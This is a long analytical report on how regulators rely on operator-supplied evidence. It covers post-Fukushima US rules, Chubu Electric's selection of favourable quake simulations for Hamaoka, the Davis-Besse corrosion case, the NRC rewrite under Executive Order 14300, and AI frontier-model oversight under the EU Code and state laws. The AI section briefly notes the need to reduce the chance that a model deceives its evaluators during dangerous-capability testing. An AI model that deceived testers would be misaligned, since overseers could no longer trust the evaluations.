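These estimates could soon affect other decisions, because the NRC's July 2026 proposal would let licensees use risk estimates to decide whether some plant changes need approval. If a licensee's risk model overestimates how well its portable equipment would work, it may underestimate the risk of a change elsewhere in the plant.

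### Who set the terms

Critics can point out that NEI presented FLEX three months before the NRC issued its order, and that the order followed NEI's approach more closely than the task force's. The industry then wrote the guidance on how to comply with the order. Plants gained portable equipment, which is relatively cheap and quick to install, but did not have to meet the task force's stricter standard for permanent equipment.

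The sequence was less one-sided than this suggests, because the task force had proposed portable equipment, enough capacity for every unit and off-site supplies five months before NEI's letter. The order also went further than the task force by requiring plants to be able to cope indefinitely instead of for 72 hours.

It is also uncertain how much safety the NRC gave up by dropping the height requirement. At Fukushima Daiichi, equipment five to six metres above TEPCO's 2009 design height would have stood at about 11 to 12 metres. The 2011 tsunami would probably have flooded much of it unless it was in a watertight enclosure, which the task force would also have accepted.

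The best argument for the industry's approach is speed. The NRC issued its blackout rule in 1988, 13 years after its first study of blackouts. After Fukushima, most of the safety improvements were in place by the end of 2016, less than six years after the accident. Even Baran wrote of broad agreement that the new equipment was the most significant of these improvements. A dispute over detailed specifications could easily have delayed that equipment.

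The NRC moved this quickly partly by accepting a guide that left the size of future floods and earthquakes to be settled later. In 2012 it imposed the order without a cost test. By 2019 the majority regarded compliance with that order as adequate, even with the gap in the guide, so any further general requirement, including one to close that gap, had to pass the backfit test.

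## False operator data at Hamaoka and Davis-Besse

NRC staff can judge an NEI guide by reading it, because the whole method is in the text. A licensee's data are harder to judge, because a false figure can look just like a true one. In 2001 the owner of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio misled the NRC about the plant's past inspections. In Japan, Chubu Electric Power spent about a decade picking favourable earthquake simulations for its Hamaoka plant, and for most of that time its regulator was much stronger than the one that had failed before Fukushima.

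### The Japanese reforms of 2012

Parliament passed the law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in June 2012, about two weeks before NAIIC published its call for an independent regulator. The NRA started work that September. It belongs to the Environment Ministry instead of METI, and the prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. Officials who join its secretariat are not allowed to return to ministries that promote nuclear power, although the law permitted exceptions for the first five years.

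Parliament also gave the NRA the power to backfit. New safety standards took effect in July 2013, and operators must show that an old reactor meets them before restarting it. In March 2014 the NRA absorbed JNES, the technical support body whose staff had run check calculations for NISA.

The NRA has shown that it can refuse an application. In 2020 its staff noticed that Japan Atomic Power, which wanted to restart a reactor at Tsuruga, had changed its descriptions of rock samples without saying so. The staff could see this because they had earlier versions of the documents. In November 2024 the NRA rejected the application because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

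The reforms made the regulator more independent and gave it more staff and stronger powers, but most of the data about a plant still came from its owner.

### How Chubu chose its earthquake waves

Hamaoka is on the coast about 200 kilometres from Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake from the Nankai Trough. Chubu shut the plant down in 2011 at the government's request. It applied for a review of Unit 4 in February 2014 and of Unit 3 in June 2015.

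Much of the review concerned the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. Chubu's January 2024 slides give 1,200 gal for the ground around Units 1 to 4, twice what TEPCO had assumed for Fukushima Daiichi in 2008. A lower figure could save Chubu money and time on strengthening the plant.

Part of the estimate came from computer simulations that build a large earthquake out of many small ones. The simulations set some details at random, such as where in each patch of the fault the waves start, so every run gives a different result. In January 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it ran 20 simulations for each case and used the one closest to their average, which it called the representative wave.

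Chubu Electric's (2026) interim report to the government covers 225 cases, each with a different assumption about the earthquake. The company admitted that in at least 105 of them, its staff had instead run many batches of 20, perhaps 100 for one case, and submitted the batch whose representative wave they preferred. Staff were doing this by about 2012.

In 2018 they began to choose a wave first and then build a batch around it. They loaded all the simulations for a case, for example 2,000 of them, into a spreadsheet and looked for waves that stayed within the level of shaking Chubu had already planned for. After picking one, they chose 19 others so that it would be the closest to the average. In some cases they checked the wave with the engineers who designed the plant's buildings and equipment before settling on it. Staff told investigators that they had built batches this way in 80 cases,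 but the contractor's reports confirmed only three.

Chubu's staff started building batches after the NRA told the company in May 2018 to assess a fault near the plant, known as A-17, and to assume that earthquakes could begin closer to the surface. Chubu changed the assumed depth from eight kilometres to five. When none of its batches then gave a suitable wave, staff made a batch that did. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, guesses that they wanted to avoid going far above 1,200 gal. He writes for a group that opposes nuclear power, but Chubu's account of how staff filtered the waves supports him. The NRA knew enough geology to make Chubu accept a more dangerous fault, but Chubu then lowered the resulting ground motion in a calculation that the NRA did not repeat.

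### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows why the NRA could not see this in Chubu's documents. Suppose an engineer runs 15 simulations in three batches of five, and only the peak shaking matters.

| Batch | Peak shaking in each simulation (gal) | Average | Simulation closest to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 850, 940, 1,020, 1,080, 1,210 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| B | 760, 900, 970, 1,050, 1,170 | 970 | 970 |
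| C | 700, 810, 890, 960, 1,090 | 890 | 890 |
| D, built from the other three | 700, 760, 810, 850, 900 | 804 | 810 |

The average of all 15 simulations is 960 gal. An honest engineer runs one batch and accepts the result. An engineer who runs all three batches and submits only batch C reports 890 gal, 7 percent below the average. One who wants 810 gal can assemble batch D and report a figure 16 percent below the average.

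A reviewer who receives only batch D and redoes the arithmetic will find no mistake, because every simulation in it is genuine and 810 is the closest to the average. But being closest to the average is a meaningful test only if the engineer ran a single batch.

Running more simulations gives an operator more waves to choose from. If the waves had a standard deviation of 20 percent (also an invented figure), the lowest representative wave from 100 batches of 20 would typically be about 12 percent below the true average. Someone who picks each wave in the batch can go lower still, as long as there are enough weak waves to fill it. Chubu had to match the shaking at many frequencies and in three directions, so it needed many simulated waves. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026), it had a contractor select favourable data from more than 1,000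 simulated waves, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

A reviewer can catch this only by seeing the discarded simulations or running a new batch. The NRA could also have told Chubu in advance which random numbers to use, which would have left Chubu far fewer simulations to choose from.

### How the NRA found out

People inside Chubu had objected for years. In August 2018, someone in the nuclear civil engineering department pointed out that the review documents didn't explain how the company selected its waves, and colleagues later argued that the documents should describe what staff actually did. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), whistleblowers raised concerns about falsified data in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed the concerns.

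Chubu had also appointed experts from outside the earthquake team in June 2018 to check its evidence, after the NRA complained that the company kept submitting documents without evidence. Wakasugi (2026), a software engineer, noted in a blog post about the later investigation that both this check and the company's internal helpline failed.

The NRA broadly accepted the ground motion at a meeting in September 2023. Its minutes (2023) list a commissioner and seven officials, including the head of earthquake and tsunami reviews, so the NRA did not lack specialists. In February 2025 it received a tip through a reporting system set up under the reactor regulation law, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*.

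NRA officials contacted Chubu in May 2025 and met its staff four times. After the first meeting, Chubu's president heard that the company could answer the NRA's questions on technical grounds. On 30 October the officials asked for the contracts and the contractor's original reports. Less than four weeks later, the civil engineering department told Chubu's compliance office that one of those reports showed that many batches had been used. The department said it had no reasonable explanation for the NRA. Chubu confessed to the NRA on 18 December and to the public on 5 January 2026.

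NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka called it "a fabrication" and said the NRA would suspend the review, Jiji Press reported in *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026). ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026) dates the suspension to December.

In July 2026 the NRA's secretariat reported that Chubu had rewritten data in 69 of the 225 sets after the questions began in May 2025. Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that inspectors also found almost no records of how Chubu had set the ground motion. Chubu had already admitted that its staff instructed the contractor in meetings and emails and did not record any reasons for choosing a wave.

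In September, a committee of outside lawyers appointed by Chubu reported false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation. But top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over delays, which might have pushed staff into cheating.

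Both men resigned, and Chubu withdrew its applications but intends to apply again. It expects to write off about 380 billion yen this financial year, though its new president insists the write-off does not mean closing the plant, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026). On 26 November it gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives. It wants a former head of the civil engineering department to return half of two years' salary, Jiji Press reported in *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

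### Whistleblowing as a check

The tip exposed what a nine-year review had missed, because an insider knows about the simulations that the company threw away. But it came late, about 13 years after Chubu began selecting batches and after the NRA had accepted the result.

A tip helps only if the official who receives it handles it well. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, told the Japanese government that TEPCO had concealed damage to a reactor. Officials gave his identity to TEPCO and took two years to make the case public. The NRA did better in 2025, when it kept questioning Chubu until it reached documents that the company could not explain. But the NRA still needed someone to take the risk of reporting, and managers at Chubu had ignored earlier whistleblowers.

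### The NRA's response

On 24 November 2026 Yamanaka told a parliamentary committee that the NRA was considering whether to make operators keep important data traceable. He also said it would not run its own check calculations, which Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member, had asked for. Tatsumi said the lawyers' report showed that the people responsible had feared such checks more than anything else, and that some of the cheating would not have happened if the NRA had run them. This account comes from Shimbun Akahata (2026), his party's newspaper, which has an interest in making the NRA look weak. But the argument is plausible, because staff who expect a second calculation have to worry that it will give a higher answer.

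Requiring companies to keep records would help with part of the problem. If Chubu had been required to keep every simulation and every instruction to its contractor, an inspector could have counted the batches. But Chubu rewrote data while the NRA was questioning it, so such a rule will be weak if the company holds the only copy. It would be safer for the contractor to send its files to the NRA as soon as it finishes the work.

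Check calculations take time, and if the NRA uses the operator's own description of the faults and the ground, it will repeat any error in that description. The NRA can reasonably limit how many calculations it checks, but it should still check some, because the manipulation at Hamaoka was in the choice of runs, which a fresh calculation would test.

Nobody has published a full estimate of the cheating's effect. Yamanaka told parliament about a report that the estimated shaking was 10 to 20 percent too low. Tatsumi objected on 3 December that this figure came from a single case and was neither the average nor the maximum.

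Shimbun Akahata also reported that the NRA has since apologized for its own handling of data. When Tatsumi asked for a chart from the lawyers' report, an employee used AI to sharpen a blurred copy. The first version contained unreadable characters. In the second, the vertical axis showed acceleration instead of velocity, and the curves had changed shape. Tatsumi's office noticed the errors because it could compare the chart with the original. Yamanaka said using AI for this was inappropriate and told staff to check the accuracy of anything they produce with it.

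### Davis-Besse

At Davis-Besse the false information concerned the condition of the reactor itself. The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and if one cracks, acidic water can leak onto the lid.

Early in 2001, operators found dangerous cracks in nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors for information about their nozzles and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

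FirstEnergy supported this request partly by saying that it had inspected the lid during previous shutdowns and seen no sign of leaking nozzles. It did not make clear that boric acid deposits had hidden part of the lid. NRC staff were worried enough to draft an order to shut the plant, but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

During the shutdown, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found that it had moved. Next to it, acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC later estimated that the damage had created a roughly six in a thousand chance of core damage over the previous year. That is more than 100 times the average annual risk from blackouts before the 1988 rule.

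The hole had been growing for several years, so the extra weeks caused little of the damage. But they still carried a risk that the NRC had not understood when it agreed to them.

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that staff had agreed to the delay largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The office also thought the NRC had informally come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although by law it needed only to lack reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected these conclusions and defended the decision as a technical judgement. He had a point, because staff had weighed the risk of cracking and got FirstEnergy to accept an earlier date. But by then every other US reactor of the same design had been found to have cracked or leaking nozzles, so staff had strong grounds to insist on 31 December.

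The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in its own May 2004 review that the NRC should have noticed the corrosion but lacked accurate information about the plant. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer and so asked fewer questions. Inspectors knew that boric acid was clogging air coolers and rust was clogging radiation monitor filters, but did not recognize what these signs meant. GAO also criticized the risk estimate behind the delay and found that the NRC had no proper guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant.

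FirstEnergy paid the NRC a fine of $5.45 million in 2005, the largest the agency had ever imposed. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries convicted two former employees and acquitted a contractor. An NRC hearing board later overturned a ban on one of the convicted men working in the nuclear industry, because the agency's staff had not proved that he knew his statements were false. Proving what individuals had known was difficult even with the physical evidence.

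### Would more expertise have been enough?

More expertise would have helped at Davis-Besse. An inspector who understood boric acid corrosion might have connected the rust in the filters with the deposits on the lid without relying on FirstEnergy's letters. Photographs from a shutdown in April 2000 show rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. But expertise would not have settled when to shut the reactor down, because the NRC staff already suspected that nozzles were leaking, had the legal power to act and had drafted a shutdown order.

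At Hamaoka, the NRA's specialists were skilled enough to win a long argument about geology, but they did not have the contractor's reports. A better seismologist reading the documents the NRA had would probably still have accepted the representative waves, because Chubu had chosen the numbers to pass such a review.

The NRA would not have needed to read all the supporting documents, which came to about 78,000 pages for Unit 4 alone. Chubu's interim report found that the contractor's records revealed the manipulation in 108 of 225 cases. If the NRA had asked for the records of five cases chosen at random, it would have had about a 96 percent chance of getting at least one of these. In such a case, staff would only have needed to notice that the contractor had produced more than one batch.

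The calculation assumes that Chubu would have handed over the original records. Chubu would have been more likely to do so during a routine check in 2019 than in 2025, when it knew that the NRA suspected something.

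## The rewrite of US nuclear rules under Executive Order 14300

The NRC began rewriting most of its rules under Executive Order 14300, which Donald Trump signed on 23 May 2025. In the order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), he blamed the agency for the small number of new US reactors and accused it of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost. The rewrite affects who supplies the NRC's evidence and who checks it.

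### What the order requires and how far the NRC has got

The order gave the NRC nine months, until 23 February 2026, to propose new rules and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish them. The NRC must decide on an application to build and run a new reactor within 18 months, and on an application to keep an existing one running within a year. It must reconsider the assumption behind its radiation limits, which is that harm is proportional to the dose, however small. It must also reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its inspection programme and cut staff, although it may add people to license new reactors. The order required the NRC to work on the rules with the White House budget office and its own team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative.

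In March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 rules. Three were complete, and 16 were at the proposal stage, all with publication dates after the February deadline. A final rule giving the NRC more flexibility in its mandatory licensing hearings took effect on 15 May, according to the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). The agency then proposed eight rules with comment periods in July and August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, said the NRC had nearly finished proposing the whole set. But the NRC did not expect to complete its main overhaul of reactor licensing until December, after the second deadline.

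### Test data from the Energy and War Departments

The NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the order in October 2026. The rule concerns demonstration reactors, which the Department of Energy and the Department of War (the new name for the Department of Defense) can authorize without an NRC licence. A company that later wants to sell the design commercially needs an NRC licence.

Companies with new kinds of reactor already had to use analyses, tests, prototypes or operating experience to show that the safety features would work. Under the NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, they can now also cite an earlier authorization by either department. They must explain how it satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any differences in the design, the site, the hazards or the safety assumptions. For example, a company might test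 a small reactor in a desert and then want to build a version with twice the power beside a river. The larger core will produce about twice as much heat after it shuts down, so the company has to show that the cooling system can remove it. The company also has to address the risk of flooding, since the desert test will provide little evidence about it.

The order told the NRC to look only at risks from the new commercial use, not those the other departments had already addressed. The NRC's rule is more cautious. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a copy of the agency's announcement, says the NRC will still evaluate the safety of commercial projects independently. The NRC received 136 comment submissions and clarified in response that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement.

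The Nuclear Energy Institute had wanted much more. Its *Accelerating NRC Reform* (July 2025) proposed that the NRC license within six months any design the two departments had approved or tested, and limit its review to matters the law assigns only to the NRC. It also proposed that the three agencies eventually recognize each other's approvals. The October rule lets an applicant use an earlier approval as evidence, but not as a substitute for the NRC's own approval.

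There is a good case for this version, since ignoring measurements from a working reactor would be wasteful. Tests are especially useful for checking computer models of temperature and flow, such as the one Mitsubishi got wrong for San Onofre. They are much less useful for estimating how often rare accidents happen. If a reactor runs for t years without a particular accident, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that the accident happens less than about 3/t times a year. Showing a frequency below 10⁻⁴ a year this way would take about 30,000 years of operation without the accident.

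The NRC also has to consider who produced the evidence. The Energy Department promotes nuclear power as well as authorizing test reactors, so its approval is weaker evidence than the underlying data. The new rule will work well if NRC staff can get those data, including results from failed tests, and have time to analyse them.

### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is one of the few bodies that check the NRC staff's work. The Commission appoints up to 15 part-time members to four-year terms. By law it must review applications to build or operate a power reactor, and its reports must be public unless they contain secrets.

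Congress wrote these duties into law in 1957 with Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, in mind. A year earlier, the committee had told the Atomic Energy Commission that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe. The agency issued a construction permit anyway and did not publish the committee's report. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966 because a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, which was not one of the problems the committee had raised.

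The committee has since caught errors that others missed or accepted. It persuaded NRC staff that the industry's "trigger values" were a poor test of emergency generators. In 2020 its members pointed out that the chain reaction in a small reactor designed by NuScale might restart after some accidents. Boron in the cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down, but water with little boron could collect outside the core and then flow back in. NuScale changed the design.

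Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus its reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The NRC published a rule to do this on 17 November 2026. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investment newsletter that favours the change, gives the main provisions:

- The committee will no longer automatically review applications to renew a reactor's licence. The NRC expects 85 of these.
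- It will stop reviewing the NRC's safety research programme every three years.
- It will need the Commission's approval to start general studies of its own.
- Its reports will not cover security, emergency planning outside the plant or routine radiation protection.

The Commission can still refer an unusual renewal to the committee.

Gayed describes the old renewal reviews as a bottleneck, but they seem to be a small one, judging by the NRC's estimates. Each review takes 87.5 hours, or about two weeks of one person's time, plus $23,000 in travel. All 85 would take about 7,400 hours. The NRC expects to save 73,100 hours, nearly ten times as much, by ending the reviews of its research. However, applicants have to wait for renewal review meetings, which can delay a decision by more than the hours a review takes, so the benefit to licensees could be larger than one would expect from these estimates.

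But without the research reviews, outsiders will have one less way to tell whether the NRC's own research is good enough to check what licensees submit.

Renewals will also no longer get a second review, in which the committee could notice problems at individual plants that the NRC's staff had missed.

The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule and called it "reflective of our mission", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC issued it as a direct final rule, a form agencies use for changes they expect nobody to oppose. It takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. Such comments led the NRC (2026) to withdraw one amendment from an earlier direct final rule, *The Sunset Rule* (2025), on the day the rest took effect.

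### The overhaul of reactor licensing

The NRC issued its main proposal on 1 July 2026. The 553-page document covers how companies choose sites for plants and how they license, build, modify and dismantle them (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Companies could begin some kinds of construction as soon as the NRC accepts an application for review, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. The proposal would also change 10 CFR 50.59 to let licensees approve more of their own modifications. In September the NRC proposed a second set of changes to licensing and oversight.

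Two parts of the July proposal closely resemble what NEI had recommended a year earlier. The table compares NEI's text with the NRC's drafts, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described them:

| Subject | NEI, July 2025 | NRC, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Events a plant's design must withstand | Frequency of at least 10⁻⁴ a year, with uncertainty taken into account in the margin | At least 10⁻⁴ a year at the upper 95% confidence bound |
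| Rarer events to consider | Down to 10⁻⁶ a year | Down to 10⁻⁶ a year at the same bound |
| Cliff-edge effects in rarer events | No required analysis unless they evidently apply to the design | Applicants must address them |
| Dose below 25 rem if safety systems fail | One of three ways to qualify for lighter rules on siting, security, emergency planning and other matters | Puts a reactor in the lower of two tiers for studying site hazards |

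The NRC's draft has the same frequency limits as NEI's, but it is more specific about how to treat uncertainty. If an applicant's best estimate of a flood's frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, with an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the best estimate is below the limit but the upper bound is above it. The NRC's draft uses the upper bound, so the plant's design has to withstand the flood.

The NRC did not accept NEI's position on cliff edges, which are points where a slightly worse event causes much worse damage. For example, a flood a few centimetres above a doorstep can disable every generator in a room. The disagreement over cliff edges is probably the most important difference between the two texts, because the Fukushima accident involved one. Kondo had used the same term to explain the limits of Japan's severe-accident plans.

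The similarities do not show that the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) persuaded the NRC. Both texts refer to earlier work on licensing advanced reactors, and the 25-rem limit is linked to a 2004 consensus standard. NEI published its recommendations two months after the order, and NEI's *A Game Plan for Safety and Efficiency at the NRC* said that the order already contained many reforms the industry had been proposing. The NRC did consider some of NEI's recommendations, since it held a public meeting on how its staff would evaluate the ones on digital controls, but considering proposals is part of the agency's job.

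The frequency limits make the applicant's estimates more important. TEPCO's estimate of how often a tsunami would exceed Fukushima Daiichi's design height was roughly at the NRC's proposed limit, so how the company had calculated the uncertainty would determine whether such a tsunami counted as a design-basis event. A regulator that uses these limits has to be able to check that calculation.

The advisory committee supported the July proposal overall but found several gaps. One concerns the 25-rem test, in which an applicant assumes safety systems fail and calculates the dose at the plant's boundary. The draft guidance did not make clear whether the test covers a sudden rise in power when the reactor fails to shut down, which could be the worst accident for some very small reactors. For example, a reactor that would give a dose of 15 rem after a loss of cooling and 60 rem after a power surge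 would be in the lower tier only if the applicant left out the surge.

The committee also questioned the guidance's statement that complying with the existing rules inherently gives a plant enough layers of protection. The NRC wrote those rules for large water-cooled reactors, and reactors with other coolants may fail in different ways. The committee warned that the NRC had written so many changes so quickly that they might contradict each other.

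The committee was not always more cautious than the NRC, however. The proposal includes simpler quality assurance rules, which might remove the need for the NRC to oversee suppliers. The NRC would allow these rules only for repeat copies of a reactor, while the committee suggested considering them for first-of-a-kind reactors too. San Onofre is a reason to prefer the NRC's version, because the failure there was in verifying a supplier's new design.

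### Staff, inspections and the commissioners' independence

The NRC is taking on this work with fewer people. Its 2026 fee rule shows a loss of about 121 regulatory staff, or about 179,000 hours of work a year. That is roughly the time the minimum inspection programme of 2007 would have needed for 90 reactors, although many of these employees would have worked on licences rather than inspections, so the comparison only indicates the size of the loss. The NRC also announced a major reorganization in February 2026.

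Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) reported that the NRC had overhauled its reactor oversight programme and the programme that lets employees formally record disagreements. NEI had recommended dropping some routine inspections, closing the NRC's regional offices and "streamlining" its research office and its inspector general. The NRC relied on its own research to test the industry's claims before the blackout rule, and on its inspector general to examine its conduct at San Onofre and Davis-Besse. Cutting spending on those two offices would save little compared with the cost of a reactor and could make the NRC's mistakes harder to find.

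The commissioners have also become less independent of the White House. By law, a president may remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving any such reason. A February 2025 executive order had already required independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review.

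A commissioner who could lose the job for disagreeing has a reason to keep quiet, though outsiders cannot tell how much this has changed the commissioners' votes. Fewer public dissents would mean less evidence about the NRC's decisions. The two dissents from the 2019 post-Fukushima rule are some of the best evidence about what the NRC gave up.

### Arguments over the rewrite

Supporters argue that the old rules were slow and expensive, and often had little to do with risk. In the NRC's announcement, chairman Ho Nieh said the July proposal "strips out rigid frameworks". The advisory committee agreed that some requirements were outdated, and that a very small reactor doesn't need the same site studies as a large one. The policy also predates the executive order, since Congress told the NRC in the 2024 ADVANCE Act not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

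The order's own evidence against the NRC is weaker. It states that only two of the reactors the agency has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. But this means the NRC also approved reactors that never did, and companies can abandon a licensed project because of construction costs or low demand for electricity.

Critics are more concerned about the NRC's role. The order requires the agency to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, which partly restores the mix of promotion and regulation that Congress ended in 1974. Even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports many of the proposals, said the NRC must add guardrails to protect public health. In June 2026 the Alliance asked for a public meeting of the commissioners on the rewrite. In a reply published by the NRC, Nieh pointed to the comment periods and to public meetings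 with staff.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that AI companies' demand for power is one reason nuclear rules are being loosened. The order's first paragraph gives this some support by listing artificial intelligence among the industries that nuclear power could supply. The order also sets a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. But NEI had been calling for major reform for over a decade, and the rewrite also covers medical uses of radioactive material and the disposal of low-level waste, which have nothing to do with data centres. AI companies' demand probably made the rewrite more urgent, but most of the proposals have older origins.

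## What AI regulators take from AI developers

No law in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom requires a company to get a licence before it releases an AI model. Governments still want to know how dangerous the most capable models are, and most of what they know comes from frontier developers, the companies that train those models. Much of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon.

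The main arrangements differ in who does the testing and in what a public body can do about the results:

| Arrangement | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who holds the model and the records | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, to a standard in the Code | The developer and outside evaluators | The developer | No prior approval, but the EU can demand information or access and recall a model |
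| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | The developer, which publishes its safety framework | No prior approval |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Security agencies | The National Security Agency | The developer holds the model; the benchmarks are classified | None in the order, though the government has used export controls |
| US Commerce Department's testing centre | The centre | The centre | The developer holds the model; the centre has stopped publishing its reports | None |
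| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute | The developer holds the model; the institute has its own test results | None |

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet the Act's duties, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

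Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which was published on 10 July 2025, according to the law firm AKD's summary, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts led four working groups and took comments on successive drafts. Participants could comment in writing on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 30 March. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that nearly 1,000 people or organizations took part in the whole process.

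Developers took part too, but they must have been a small minority. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the leaders of the group behind the safety chapter wrote that they expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. By contrast, plant operators employed almost everyone on the core team for Revision 5 of NEI 13-10.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) leaves the tests to the developers. Signatories accept that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art" to assess and reduce risks, but they may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

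One appendix applies this standard to elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers may have to give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. They should also match the skills of the people who might misuse it, and reduce the chance that the model deceives them. The institute, which campaigns on AI risks, compared these requirements with the practice of eight developers. It noted that one developer had reported results from weapons-related tests in which the model had five attempts at a task.

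The number of attempts a model gets at a task can decide whether a developer classes it as dangerous. If a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. A developer that counts any success and sets its danger threshold at 50 percent would class the model as safe with one attempt and dangerous with five. Under the Code, the developer makes the initial choice of test method.

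According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another appendix provides for independent external evaluators, and the signatory is responsible for arranging them.

### Signing the Code and following an NRC guide

The European Commission (2025) says developers can rely on the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice to comply with their duties for models with systemic risk. AKD adds that signing the code reduces paperwork and gives a company more legal certainty than other ways of complying. A company that doesn't sign can show by other means that it meets the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

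An endorsed NRC guide has much the same legal effect, but the NRC endorses a particular text. When its staff objected to the term "safety-related" in NEI 13-10, they could supply a replacement. A plant can also keep using an old version of a guide for years. The EU's phrase "state of the art" has no fixed content, so the standard can rise as testing improves without anyone rewriting the Code. That suits a technology that changes every few months, but it leaves more room for argument about what a company has promised. The chapter calls for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to keep issuing guidance on how to comply.

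The NRC has to license a commercial power reactor before it can operate, but the AI Office does not have to approve a model before the developer releases it. The office's main powers, which are to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, began only on 2 August 2026. Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025.

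The right of access is the most valuable of these powers, because the AI Office could use it to run its own tests, as the NRC does in its confirmatory analysis. Recalls will work best for models that run only on the developer's computers, because a company cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded.

### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to write and publish their own frameworks for managing serious risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law relies on companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the relevant expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later rules, since legislating too early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave the public exposed.

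SB 53 has developers write their own frameworks, but California's system for checking them is less developed. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* still listed basic questions for the state to settle, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also concluded that the state needed a stronger system for evaluating models. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act also has developers write and publish their own frameworks.

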